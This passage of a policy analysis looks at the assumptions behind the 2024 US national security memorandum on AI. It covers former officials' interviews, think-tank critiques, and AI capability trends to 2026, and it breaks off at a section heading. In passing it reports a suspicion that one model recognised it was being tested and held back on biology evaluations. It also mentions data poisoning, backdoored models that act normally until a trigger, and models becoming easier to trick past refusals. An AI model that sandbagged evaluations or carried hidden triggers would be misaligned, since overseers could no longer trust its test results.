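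Officials who believed that transformative AI would arrive by 2029 could also have had good reasons not to say so in public. According to CSIS, Maher Bitar of the National Security Council staff had said in June 2024 that the memorandum would be "speaking to many audiences at once". A public prediction of transformative AI by 2029 might have persuaded some generals to move faster, but it might also have alarmed allies, encouraged rivals to spend more and looked foolish if it was wrong.

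Allen raised this problem with Buchanan when they discussed the administration's October 2022 limits on chip exports to China. He pointed out that the law requires officials to give certain justifications for such a rule, but not to list every reason they had in mind. He asked whether Buchanan had already been thinking about large general-purpose models at that time. Buchanan said he had long been convinced that computing power was important for AI, and so for national security. He would not speak for the colleagues who had helped him develop the policy, and said he had never had that conversation with them.

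## What its authors said after leaving office

After the Biden administration ended on 20 January 2025, the people who had shaped NSM-25 could speak more freely about what they expected from AI. Ben Buchanan had avoided the subject of AGI at CSIS in December 2024, but three months later he told an interviewer that something like it would arrive within about four years.

A remark that a former official makes after leaving office could be evidence of what he believed in 2024, what he believed when he spoke, or what he took the memorandum to mean. These are easy to confuse. If he says in late 2025 that AI progress is accelerating, he is describing his view at that time, and he may have thought something different while he was helping to write NSM-25.

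### Buchanan's expectation of something like AGI

In a March 2025 interview with New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, Buchanan said he disliked the term AGI. He doubted that AI would meet the full definition within about four years, but he expected something like it by then. That means early 2029, which is within the limit for reading (b), transformative AI within about five years of the signing. According to *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, an article about the interview in the newsletter Understanding AI, Buchanan believed that transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade.

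He expressed this view in March 2025, but he had been in office until January and is unlikely to have formed it in a few weeks. It doesn't contradict his remark in December that general-purpose systems were valuable even without general intelligence, because someone can expect AGI and still want a policy that works without it.

Buchanan told Klein that the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming". He said it would not arrive during their time in office, so their successors would have to deal with it. He was describing Biden's AI policy as a whole, and his examples were the AI Safety Institute and the limits on chip exports. Since NSM-25 set out the institute's duties, his description applies to at least part of the memorandum.

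Klein was frustrated that people who predicted such an important technology had so little to propose. Buchanan replied that a government should understand what it is doing before it acts. He thought a person could consistently believe that a transformative technology was coming soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028.

The memorandum has no plan for the day a model could automate AI research, which had seemed to suggest that its drafters did not expect that day by 2029. Buchanan's reply shows that a senior official could expect very powerful AI soon and still not think a detailed plan was useful. His reason is not wholly convincing, because an agency could have spent 180 days setting out options without committing anyone to them, and he was defending his own record. Still, the missing plan is weaker evidence against reading (b) than it first appeared.

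### Sullivan's "distinct possibility"

Jake Sullivan was interviewed for The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, recorded about a week after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. He said government policy had to treat transformative AI in the next couple of years as "a distinct possibility", and that he had taken that possibility seriously as national security adviser. But he did not think it was inevitable, or certain by 2027, 2028 "or even 2030", because very capable people disagreed about how long the remaining steps would take.

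His speech on the day of publication closely matches his claim about his time in office, so the claim doesn't depend on his memory alone. In the speech, he described experts who expected exponential growth and others who expected a plateau. He said then that the fast scenario could happen "well within this decade", but in the interview he said it could happen in a couple of years.

His reading since leaving office may explain the change. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, after the memorandum was issued, is a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. He said he had shared it "extremely broadly" and had called people to ask how right it was. Some technologists told him it was totally credible, and others thought it less so.

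Sullivan also said he had a hard time with abstractions such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, leading to a "nation of geniuses in a data center". He preferred to list concrete risks and opportunities and ask whether the government could do anything about each one. Section 3.3 of NSM-25 fits this approach. It lists its test for automated AI development alongside those for cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and the drafters did not discuss how such a capability might change everything else.

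In 2025 he advised "preparation and flexibility," by which he meant that the government should develop rules and tools, and decide when to use them as the technology became clearer. He took the same position in 2024. It is reading (c), in which the drafters had no forecast.

### What they said the memorandum was for

The former officials differed about how soon powerful AI would arrive but largely agreed about the memorandum's purpose. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that it was a message to agencies that the United States led in frontier AI but was "behind the curve" in using AI for national security and had to move faster.

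Buchanan gave a similar account in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. He recalled the line about a paradigm shift within AI and explained that it concerned how quickly the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies could start using a new model from Google or Anthropic, including on classified networks. He also wanted them to redesign their work around the models, as factory owners had once redesigned factories around engines and electricity. His examples, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, came out after he had left office, but he had described the same concern at CSIS.

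Officials had a reason to worry about adoption that did not depend on AI continuing to improve. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that for basically his whole time in the White House, people could not use AI models on government computers, even on unclassified networks. Sullivan said he used them much less in office than he did afterwards.

The host, Jordan Schneider, suggested that AI might change how agencies are organised, as well as the tools they use. Buchanan agreed. He said the administration had raised the question but made only "the very beginnings of gestures" towards an answer, partly because "the tech wasn't there" in 2023 and 2024. Although he expected something like AGI by 2029, he and his colleagues had not worked out how agencies should reorganise for it. He did not mean that they had ignored future models, since he added that "you can only skate to where the puck is going".

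### What the agencies expected

Teddy Collins worked at DeepMind for five years before joining the Biden White House, where he helped write NSM-25. In July 2025 he co-hosted ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview with the former Secretary of the Navy. Danzig worried that officials would put off hard work because they thought AGI would soon change everything. Collins had found the opposite problem more common.

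When Collins talked to people in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, they would agree that AI was a very big deal, then name one well-defined process that it might speed up by 30 per cent in the next 18 months. He called this "limited incrementalist thinking". He wanted officials to consider much deeper changes, and thought they were often blind to "the long tail of really transformative possibilities".

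Collins's account is the best evidence available of how expectations differed while officials were preparing the memorandum. At least one drafter had transformative AI in mind and wanted the agencies to think about it. But Collins placed it in the tail of the distribution, among the less likely outcomes, so he was asking people to consider a possibility rather than predicting it. In the same conversation, he attributed to "some people" the idea that such capabilities might come fairly soon. The agency staff he described, whose colleagues worked on the memorandum, expected far less.

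Collins also explained section 1(g), where the drafters suggested that a shared, general-purpose system might replace many "bespoke tools". He said agencies had traditionally built a separate narrow system for each job, but general-purpose models took so much computing power that offices had to pool their resources. Danzig largely agreed, but pointed out that the government mostly runs models that companies have already trained, which takes much less computing power than training them. Both men were discussing a problem of budgets and organisation that would exist whether or not the shared system became an AGI.

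Collins told ChinaTalk that a huge part of his job was translating between the language of Silicon Valley and that of national security. A drafter with that job might write "more powerful and general-purpose" where someone in Silicon Valley would say "AGI". Collins called NSM-25 "the first of the baby steps" and thought the government was still very far from where it needed to be.

### The reasons officials leave out

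At CSIS, Buchanan had declined to say whether his colleagues already had large general-purpose models in mind when they limited chip exports to China in October 2022. Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, answered that question on 4 September 2025 in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said that language models had been "a big focus", and that officials had talked about computers for nuclear modelling and weapons design because people could understand those uses most easily. Those uses were real, he said, but not on a scale that the controls would much affect.

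Buchanan defended the published reasons as completely true in his own ChinaTalk interview, and said the controls were sensible with or without AGI. The two accounts are compatible, because the published reasons could be true without being the main ones.

So some of the officials around NSM-25 had already given the public a narrower case for a policy than the one that persuaded them. They could have done the same in 2024, so the lack of any mention of AGI in the memorandum is even weaker evidence of what they believed. But in 2022 they had played down the promise of language models, and NSM-25 discusses large general-purpose models openly. Reading (b) would need a further unstated reason in 2024, such as an expectation of AGI by 2029, and Chhabra's remark about 2022 is not evidence of that.

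### Hindsight, reputation and new employers

The table separates what each man said about the past from what he believed when he spoke.

| Speaker and date | About his time in office | View when speaking | Account of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, March 2025 | Powerful AI would come after the administration left | Something like AGI within about four years | A foundation for successors |
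| Collins, July 2025 | Agencies thought too narrowly about AI | Government still far behind | The first of several "baby steps" |
| Sullivan, summer 2025 | He took early transformative AI very seriously | A distinct possibility, but not certain by 2030 | A push for faster adoption |
| Chhabra, September 2025 | Language models were a big focus in 2022 | Transformative capabilities within three years | Chip controls explained by their most familiar uses |
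| Buchanan, late 2025 | "The tech wasn't there" in 2023 and 2024 | Progress, if anything, accelerating | "Top cover and direction" for agencies |

The second column is the most useful for interpreting NSM-25, but also the most prone to hindsight bias. After a year of impressive new models, someone who gave fast progress a 30 per cent chance in 2024 may sincerely remember having thought it likely.

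Buchanan told ChinaTalk that many hypotheses he held in 2021 "have come true", particularly about AI's importance to national security and the central role of computing power. The claim about computing power can be partly checked, because he argued in Foreign Affairs in 2020 that the United States should focus on computing power instead of data. That article does not establish when he expected AGI. He later cited AlphaEvolve as evidence that AI was starting to improve itself. This Google system had found a better way to multiply matrices, one of the core calculations in training AI. Google announced it in 2025, so it could not have shaped his views while he was working on NSM-25.

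Former officials also want to look as if they saw things coming. Sullivan's position is convenient in another way, because it is hard to prove wrong. He took the possibility of transformative AI in 2028 seriously but never said it was certain. His account is credible mainly because he said much the same in October 2024.

Their new jobs are another reason to treat their statements with caution. By late 2025 Buchanan was advising Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies, as he disclosed in the interview, and Chhabra had become Anthropic's head of national security policy. In September Chhabra told ChinaTalk that "we still think" transformative capabilities would appear over the next three years, but that people should discount this "in a healthy way".

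Chhabra used firmer wording when he testified for the company before a Senate subcommittee on 2 December. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), he wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", meaning by January 2029. He also wrote that the Biden administration, in which he had been a senior official, had not taken "decisive or rapid enough" action to maintain the American lead.

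Anthropic sells advanced AI and was asking Congress for strict limits on chip exports to China, and forecasting a short timeline made that request more urgent. Chhabra may well have believed the forecast. He had already told ChinaTalk that he would have liked to do more, faster, when he was in government. But testimony written for an employer is poor evidence of what he thought in October 2024.

Collins, by contrast, had worked at an AI company before he entered government, so a later job is less likely to explain his interest in transformative AI. That background may also have made his outlook unusual among the people who worked on the memorandum.

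### From a drafter's belief to the text

Together these remarks make a serious case for reading (b), that the authors thought transformative AI was close and wrote as much as a cautious bureaucracy would accept. The White House's special adviser for AI expected something like AGI by early 2029. The national security adviser thought transformative AI might come even sooner, and a drafter was pressing agencies to take such possibilities seriously. Some of the orders, including permanent testing of frontier models, a test for automated AI development, and faster permits for power, look like the foundation Buchanan described.

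The argument is weakest where it infers the memorandum's assumptions from its authors' views. NSM-25 was a presidential order, and agencies had to follow its wording regardless of what Buchanan expected. Many people had shaped that wording, including the intelligence agency and Defense Department staff whom Sullivan thanked on the day of publication.

Suppose an early draft had said that transformative AI was likely by 2029, and that ten offices had to approve the sentence, each with an 80 per cent chance of accepting it. If they decided independently, the chance that all ten accepted it would be 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real offices influence each other, but a forecast that most officials would accept can easily be cut from a text that everyone has to approve.

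The lack of a forecast in NSM-25 is therefore poor evidence that no drafter wanted one. Some of them quite likely held a view close to reading (b) in 2024, but working on the document did not by itself make that view government policy. The orders that look like a foundation for transformative AI would also suit an official who expected several more years of ordinary progress.

The authors also had no common forecast that could fill the gap. Sullivan was jointly responsible for preparing the memorandum, so his expectations have at least as good a claim to represent it as Buchanan's. Even in the summer of 2025, after reading *AI 2027* and asking technologists about it, he would not say that transformative AI was certain to arrive by 2030.

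## How outside analysts and critics read its assumptions

Readers outside the government could rely only on the public text of NSM-25, its companion framework and officials' remarks. In the few months after its release, think-tank researchers, lawyers and campaigners published more than a dozen responses. Most argued about whether the government was backing the right kind of AI, whether that AI worked well enough, and whether agencies could carry out the orders, and few addressed whether the drafters expected AGI.

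### The comparison with NSC-68

Gregory Allen compared the memorandum with NSC-68 when he interviewed Ben Buchanan in December 2024. In the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he described NSC-68 as the first big statement of what life would be like in an era of nuclear weapons. He and Isaac Goldston had already made the comparison in their explainer for CSIS, which called the memorandum a landmark strategy towards "a transformative technology".

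NSC-68 was a secret report that State and Defense Department officials gave President Truman in April 1950, less than eight months after the first Soviet atomic test. It argued that only a rapid build-up of American and allied strength could contain the Soviet Union. It forecast that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 atomic bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954. It called the second date critical because 100 bombs landing on American targets would seriously damage the country.

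NSC-68 described in 1950 what its drafters feared and when they expected it, but the public text of NSM-25 gives no date for any AI capability. The comparison is uneven, though, because NSC-68 stayed secret until 1975. Its closest counterpart may be NSM-25's classified annex on adversary threats, which could contain dated forecasts.

Allen's remark that the memorandum was "wrestling openly" with AGI doesn't fit the public text, which never mentions AGI. Neither does the explainer he wrote with Goldston. The closest passages are section 1(e), on AI becoming "more powerful and general-purpose", and the order to test whether models can automate AI development. Both can be read as indirect references to AGI.

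Allen and Goldston drew a better-supported conclusion about the chip export controls of October 2022. In writing, officials had justified those controls by citing China's military use of advanced chips, especially for weapons of mass destruction. Some allies thought this an incomplete reason for reversing 25 years of trade policy. Allen and Goldston wrote that NSM-25 made it clear that the strategic importance of frontier AI had been a larger, mostly unstated reason. Tarun Chhabra largely confirmed this in 2025, when he said language models had been a big focus in 2022. But frontier AI could be important enough to justify export controls without being close to AGI.

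### A strategy for competition

Most think-tank commentators read NSM-25 as a plan to stay ahead of China. Hanna Dohmen of CSET wrote that competition with China "looms large as a backdrop". Her colleague Jacob Feldgoise focused on the orders about chips and data centres, and Emelia Probasco on the military's slow process for licensing commercial AI. Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wrote in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* that the administration was taking seriously the danger of losing the "global AI race". The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, stressed cybersecurity and hiring, and urged regular reassessment as the technology changed.

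These readings rest on passages such as section 1(f), which warns that a slow government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". The inference is sound even though, as Allen and Goldston pointed out, the memorandum never names China. These commentators could all interpret the orders without relying on a view about AGI.

But a competition strategy still depends on some view of AI's future. Paul Scharre of CNAS had assumed an American lead of only 18 to 24 months. On that assumption, if the best models had stopped improving in October 2024, Chinese developers would have caught up by October 2026 at the latest. Agencies would still have gained from adopting AI faster, but the first objective, leading the world in developing it, would have lost most of its purpose. The competition reading therefore supports reading (a), continued progress. It does not support reading (b), transformative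 AI within about five years, because countries can compete over a technology that improves slowly.

Castro also questioned whether agencies could do what the drafters asked. He wondered why, if agencies could fix their long-standing hiring and procurement problems for AI, they had not already done so for cybersecurity or cloud computing. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS also thought it was harder to impose an integrated approach on agencies that resist reform than to write one into a memorandum. Both doubted the assumption that government could carry out the memorandum, and their doubts would apply however quickly AI improved.

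Caleb Withers of CNAS came closest to reading the memorandum as preparation for a leap in AI. He praised section 1(e) for recognising that it would be reckless not to prepare for dramatic advances, even in areas where current models had been "underwhelming". He also wrote, about the order for the AI Safety Institute to find ways of measuring general reasoning, that frontier models struggled to keep doing useful work towards a goal over long periods. If developers overcame this, he argued, the effects could be transformative in hacking, weapons experiments and military research. His reading fits the text because he treated the advances as possible rather than expected.

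### A bet on frontier models

Other analysts thought the drafters had committed the government to one forecast. Jack Corrigan, a CSET researcher, argued in DefenseScoop's *America goes all-in on Big AI* that security officials had accepted the largest AI companies' view that the future lay in ever-larger models. He feared "path dependency", in which the United States keeps paying for an expensive method while someone else finds a cheaper one. China was likely to be the one to find it, because American chip controls gave its developers a reason to look for cheaper methods.

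A *Foreign Policy* article excerpted in CNAS's *Trump Must Rebalance America's AI Strategy* (2024) made a similar complaint. It argued that the Biden administration was beginning to stake "the lion's share" of AI strategy on "uncertain projections" about frontier models. It recommended equal effort on other uses of AI and cited AlphaFold as a successful narrow model. Jake Sullivan had used the same protein-folding program to illustrate how fast AI was moving.

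These critics disagreed with the White House about the policy as well as about AI. Sullivan had promised to be ready for every scenario from exponential growth to a plateau, but they thought the policy was a bet on growth.

Corrigan twice overstated the memorandum's wording. He wrote that officials wanted agencies to embrace frontier models as they "become more powerful and general purpose", but his quotation omits the words "may continue to". He also wrote that the memorandum called on agencies to mitigate risks to institutions big enough to develop frontier models. The memorandum ordered an economic assessment of the American AI industry's advantages, the risks to those advantages and policies to reduce those risks. It listed such institutions as one of five subjects that the assessment "could include".

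The testing programme and much of the infrastructure work that the memorandum ordered concerned frontier models. Sam Bresnick of CSET noticed that smaller models for drones and other hardware were missing from the memorandum. He added that the military uses of frontier models were largely unproven.

Sullivan's promise was limited because his spectrum covered how fast AI might improve, but not which kind of AI might matter. Suppose that by 2028 cheap image-recognition software on drones decides battles, while large models are mainly useful for staff work. A government that had prepared for both exponential growth and a plateau in large models could still have neglected the AI that mattered most.

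The drafters may have kept the focus narrow to concentrate on what agencies lacked, since Buchanan said the Defense Department already used older kinds of AI all the time. They also directed some support beyond the largest companies. Igor Mikolic-Torreira, also of CSET, saw an effort to keep researchers outside those companies doing meaningful work, partly through the National AI Research Resource. His colleague Kyle Miller cautioned that it was unclear whether the programme would receive new computing power.

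The rest of the dispute was about how long developers could keep building larger AI models. Corrigan thought this strategy might be nearing its limits, while Withers thought it could probably continue until 2030. The drafters' cautious wording is compatible with either view. But their choice of orders makes reading (c), in which they had no forecast, somewhat less convincing, because officials with no idea which kind of AI would matter would probably have issued orders covering more kinds.

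### Whether the models were reliable enough

In the week of the memorandum's release, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published a paper with a more basic objection. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) examined the use of commercial foundation models in intelligence, surveillance and targeting. They were not responding to NSM-25, but they challenged an assumption it depends on, that such models are reliable enough for at least some national security work, or soon could be.

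Some critics considered inaccuracy inherent to frontier models because neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the data they learned from. They also thought the models impossible to secure fully, because an enemy could plant misleading examples in web pages that developers use for training, or write inputs that get past a model's safeguards. They argued that military engineers must be able to trace every part of a safety-critical system to its source, which cannot be done for a commercial model whose data and human trainers are largely unknown.

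Khlaaf and her co-authors concluded that it might be impossible to make these models secure enough for military use, and that armed forces might have to keep their AI separate from commercial models. Models built only for the military would be easier to trace, but they would still make errors. They also cited the Navy's chief information officer, who had said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

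Even a low error rate matters in targeting. Suppose software examines 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It finds 95 of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles, which is 999. Of the 1,094 vehicles it flags, fewer than 9 per cent are launchers. The software still saves work for an analyst, who can check 1,094 vehicles instead of 100,000, but a commander who attacked every flagged vehicle would mostly hit the wrong ones.

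Defense One (2024) reported the paper's warning that bad data would put innocent civilians at greater risk. Its reporter Patrick Tucker then raised the paper on the White House press call, asking about models that invent facts and raise too many false alarms. According to the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024), officials answered that security agencies were "acutely aware" of these concerns. They said agencies had to accredit any national security system as fit for its mission and were still running pilots and experiments. They added that a group of lawyers was working on new legal problems and that the White House would keep updating the Framework. They also cited the classified testing that NSM-25 required.

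The point about classified testing largely failed to address the objection, because those tests were meant to find out whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons. A model that fails to help build a bomb may still invent a source in an intelligence report. Accreditation and pilots were better answers, backed by the Framework's requirement to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions. These could show that a model makes too many mistakes for one job but not for another. They work less well against deliberate sabotage, because a model an enemy has tampered with might behave normally until it receives a particular input.

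The drafters recognized that AI could be unreliable. They told the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to account for "inaccurate outputs" when revising their policies, and listed poor performance among the risks of government AI. They assumed agencies could manage these faults, while Khlaaf and colleagues thought some were inherent, so they disagreed about AI itself rather than about what the memorandum said. Withers also thought major reliability problems remained, but he wanted the government to help overcome them.

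The AI Now researchers also complained that policymakers concentrated on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and neglected surveillance and targeting. This complaint applies better to the memorandum's testing orders than to the Framework, which restricts several surveillance and targeting uses. They also called the idea that more computation produces unforeseen new abilities an "unproven hypothesis". They were criticising the computing threshold in Biden's 2023 order, but section 1(e) of the memorandum implicitly relies on a similar premise, since the drafters moved straight from growing inputs to the prospect of more powerful AI.

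Khlaaf has kept making the argument as models have improved. In March 2026, NBC News reported that the US military was using AI to help plan air attacks on Iran. According to the AI Now Institute, she told NBC that speed was "a cover for indiscriminate targeting" when the models were so inaccurate. More capable models may make fewer errors, but capability alone does not make their training data traceable.

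Civil-liberties concerns depended less on how well AI worked. A contributor to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, called AI in these agencies a "double black box", meaning an algorithm nobody can fully explain inside an operation the public cannot see. The AI Now paper warned that a government could buy people's data from brokers, which it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, and train models on it. A highly accurate model might make this problem worse by extracting more information from the data.

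### Whether it prepared for very powerful AI

Some readers thought the government was preparing on far too small a scale. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a Hoover Institution essay by Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), argued that agencies had to check the safety of companies' products and also learn what hostile states might do with models they trained on their own data for their own purposes. Evaluators would have to develop dangerous models themselves, much as vaccine researchers work with dangerous pathogens.

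The essay describes this kind of evaluation as "plainly envisioned" in NSM-25. That is hard to confirm from the public text, where the testing orders mostly concern models that developers agree to share. The classified annex, which covers adversaries' use of AI, may go further. Zelikow and his co-authors wanted massive action in 2025, and they were more clearly right that this would need much more money and staff than the government had committed.

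They took no position on how close AGI was, but they suggested that governments prepare a "playbook of options" for AI that meaningfully improves itself, which they thought could happen in 2025. Such a playbook is close to the plan that NSM-25 lacks. Buchanan, who did forecast something like AGI, later defended having no detailed plan.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. In its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), Hamza Chaudhry welcomed NSM-25 but called it "just the start". He urged the government to replace voluntary commitments with compulsory requirements and to work with strategic competitors as well as allies. Testing under NSM-25 was indeed voluntary. Castro, however, thought the section on international governance was the weakest because American proclamations were unlikely to sway China. They disagreed about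 diplomacy, not about what the drafters had assumed AI could do.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, put AGI at the centre of its advice to the incoming administration. Its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team* proposed several parallel "moonshot" programmes to acquire AGI for national security, and said they should go beyond "mere 'pilot programs'". NSM-25 contains no such programme, and Biden's officials had offered pilots as part of their answer when Tucker asked about unreliable models.

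## AI progress since October 2024 compared with the memorandum's assumptions

When NSM-25 came out, Jack Corrigan thought that building ever-larger models might be nearing its limits as a strategy, while Caleb Withers thought developers could probably continue it until 2030. The evidence from the next two years favours Withers. AI kept improving, and by late 2026 the leading models had several of the capabilities that the memorandum had ordered tests for. It is less clear how much credit the drafters deserve, because they had claimed so little about the future.

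### Overall capability

AI models reach top scores on single benchmarks too quickly for those benchmarks to measure progress over two years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, therefore draws on more than three dozen benchmarks for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combining at least four results for each model. The index also estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models tested on several of them. According to the website Globaia, Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, at 150. Because this scale is arbitrary, only differences between scores are meaningful.

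Epoch AI has found that the best score on its index has risen linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* had earlier estimated 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a likely range of 13 to 18. At 14 points a year, the best score rose 28 points in two years, well over the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The experts at the slow end of Jake Sullivan's spectrum had expected a plateau, but none appears in this series. Their view was reasonable at the time, because the best score had stopped rising for a while as of early 2024. GPT-4 had held first place on the index for a record period, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted.

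The other main measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50%-task-completion time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and runs each model about eight times on every task. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. A model that completes 90 per cent of ten-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 10 per cent of 24-hour tasks has a horizon of two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs.

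METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Reaching 16 hours from there takes 3.1 doublings, which would be complete in February 2027 at the seven-month pace and in about May 2026 at the four-month pace. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. That result fits the four-month pace much better, although the comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in between.

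The measure has since reached its upper limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats any figure above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure cannot distinguish a model that can do a week's work from one that can do a month's. The tasks also come almost entirely from software and research, so an intelligence agency can learn little from them about whether a model can judge a foreign general's intentions.

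Progress has also been uneven. New analysts routinely learn from experience, but Epoch concluded that models struggle to do so. Its benchmark, published in July 2026, uses a complex board game to test whether models improve at a hard task by attempting it repeatedly.

### What became of the four drivers

The drafters based their cautious outlook on four drivers of AI progress: better algorithms, more efficient hardware, investment and training data. None has visibly failed, but the evidence is much better for algorithms than for the other three.

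Epoch combines its capability scores with data on training computation to estimate how much progress came from better algorithms and how much from more computation. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR's researchers study internal data, and they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they were sure that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. If capability grows faster while computation grows at the old rate, the company must be getting more capability from each unit of computation. Better methods are the obvious explanation, though better data would have the same effect.

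The evidence of hardware progress is indirect. Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new models produced text up to 30 per cent faster than their predecessors and cost less. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranked first on legal and tax benchmarks at less than half the price of frontier models. More efficient chips would lower prices, but so would more efficient software or a price war. Hardware and software gains are also hard to separate. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model has to write a small program that makes a calculation run faster on one of the company's own chips, so a model that succeeds makes existing hardware more productive.

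Anthropic, at least, was not cutting back on investment, which had looked like the driver of AI progress most likely to fail. According to The Indian Express, it finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026 and was preparing to go public. One company's training runs don't measure investment across the industry, but such a schedule would have been unlikely if the industry as a whole had been cutting back.

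Training data is the least certain. METR saw no evidence of a serious obstacle in algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But METR's researchers had changed their understanding of these obstacles several times during the study and had no confidence in the conclusion, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. The kind of data has also changed. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. Companies would not guard those answers unless they were valuable for training, and a model can produce them without limit. The memorandum's phrase about larger datasets suggests a collection of human writing, which cannot grow that way.

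### Reasoning models, which the drafters left out

The most important development of the period was the use of reinforcement learning to train language models to reason, a method that NSM-25 does not mention. The model attempts a problem and writes out its steps, a program checks the answer, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The trained model reasons at length before answering a new question, so it uses more computation on each one. The method works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming.

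OpenAI released the first two such models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, exactly six weeks before Biden signed the memorandum. In Epoch's comparison from then on, the overall frontier rose by 14 points a year, while models without this training rose by only 6. Over two years, that is a rise of 28 points compared with 12. Someone who had extrapolated from the progress of ordinary language models in October 2024 would have correctly predicted further progress but missed more than half of it.

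The comparison probably overstates the gap, because developers moved much of their effort to reasoning models and neglected the older kind. Reinforcement learning could also fairly count as one of the "compounding algorithmic improvements" in section 1(e), although that category is so broad that almost any future success would have fit it. The government did know about the new models, since the AI Safety Institute used o1-preview as a comparison when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn. But the memorandum took months to clear, so it was unlikely to reflect a six-week-old result.

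### Cyberattacks

Section 3.3 of NSM-25 named four abilities for testing. By November 2026 the two developers with the strongest models had published judgments on most of them. The table gives OpenAI's ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable released model, and Anthropic's September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Ability | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
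| Cyberattacks | Critical | Strongest of any model it had released |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High | Could help make known weapons, but not replace rare experts |
| Harmful behaviour without human direction | No separate rating | Risk of catastrophe low, raised from very low |
| Automated AI development | High | Well below its human researchers |

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first time it had used the top level of its safety framework in that area. Two years earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 36 per cent of the British institute's apprentice-level challenges. Cybersecurity saw the largest change of the four areas.

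Some evidence comes from outside the companies' own tests. Epoch saw a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos appeared, and took it as a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the UK AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier for cyber capabilities. Irregular, a private testing firm, found no improvement over the previous model. The current level of cyber capability is therefore better established than the latest rate of progress.

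PYMNTS warned banks that capabilities OpenAI had restricted to vetted security teams were on open sale two weeks later. But OpenAI planned to give the version that refuses fewer hacking requests only to a small, separately approved group. Ordinary customers get the same model with stricter refusals. The protection this gives depends on how hard those refusals are to bypass, and OpenAI had to adjust them before release because both new models had become easier to trick.

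### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic divides this danger into two levels, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

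Test results for GPT-6.2 Astra were mixed. In OpenAI's own testing, the model scored slightly lower than its predecessor on one set of biological tests and slightly higher on a harder set. Among outside groups, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz suspects that it recognised it was being tested and held back. OpenAI did find more signs of such awareness than before, but its card does not show that this lowered the biology scores, which could also reflect ordinary variation between tests.

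NSM-25 set its slowest timeline in this area, allowing 540 days for guidance on computer-based research. At 14 points a year, the capability frontier rises by about 21 points in that time, roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Guidance that officials began in 2024 with a particular model in mind would have come out when the leading models were very different.

### Harmful behaviour without human direction

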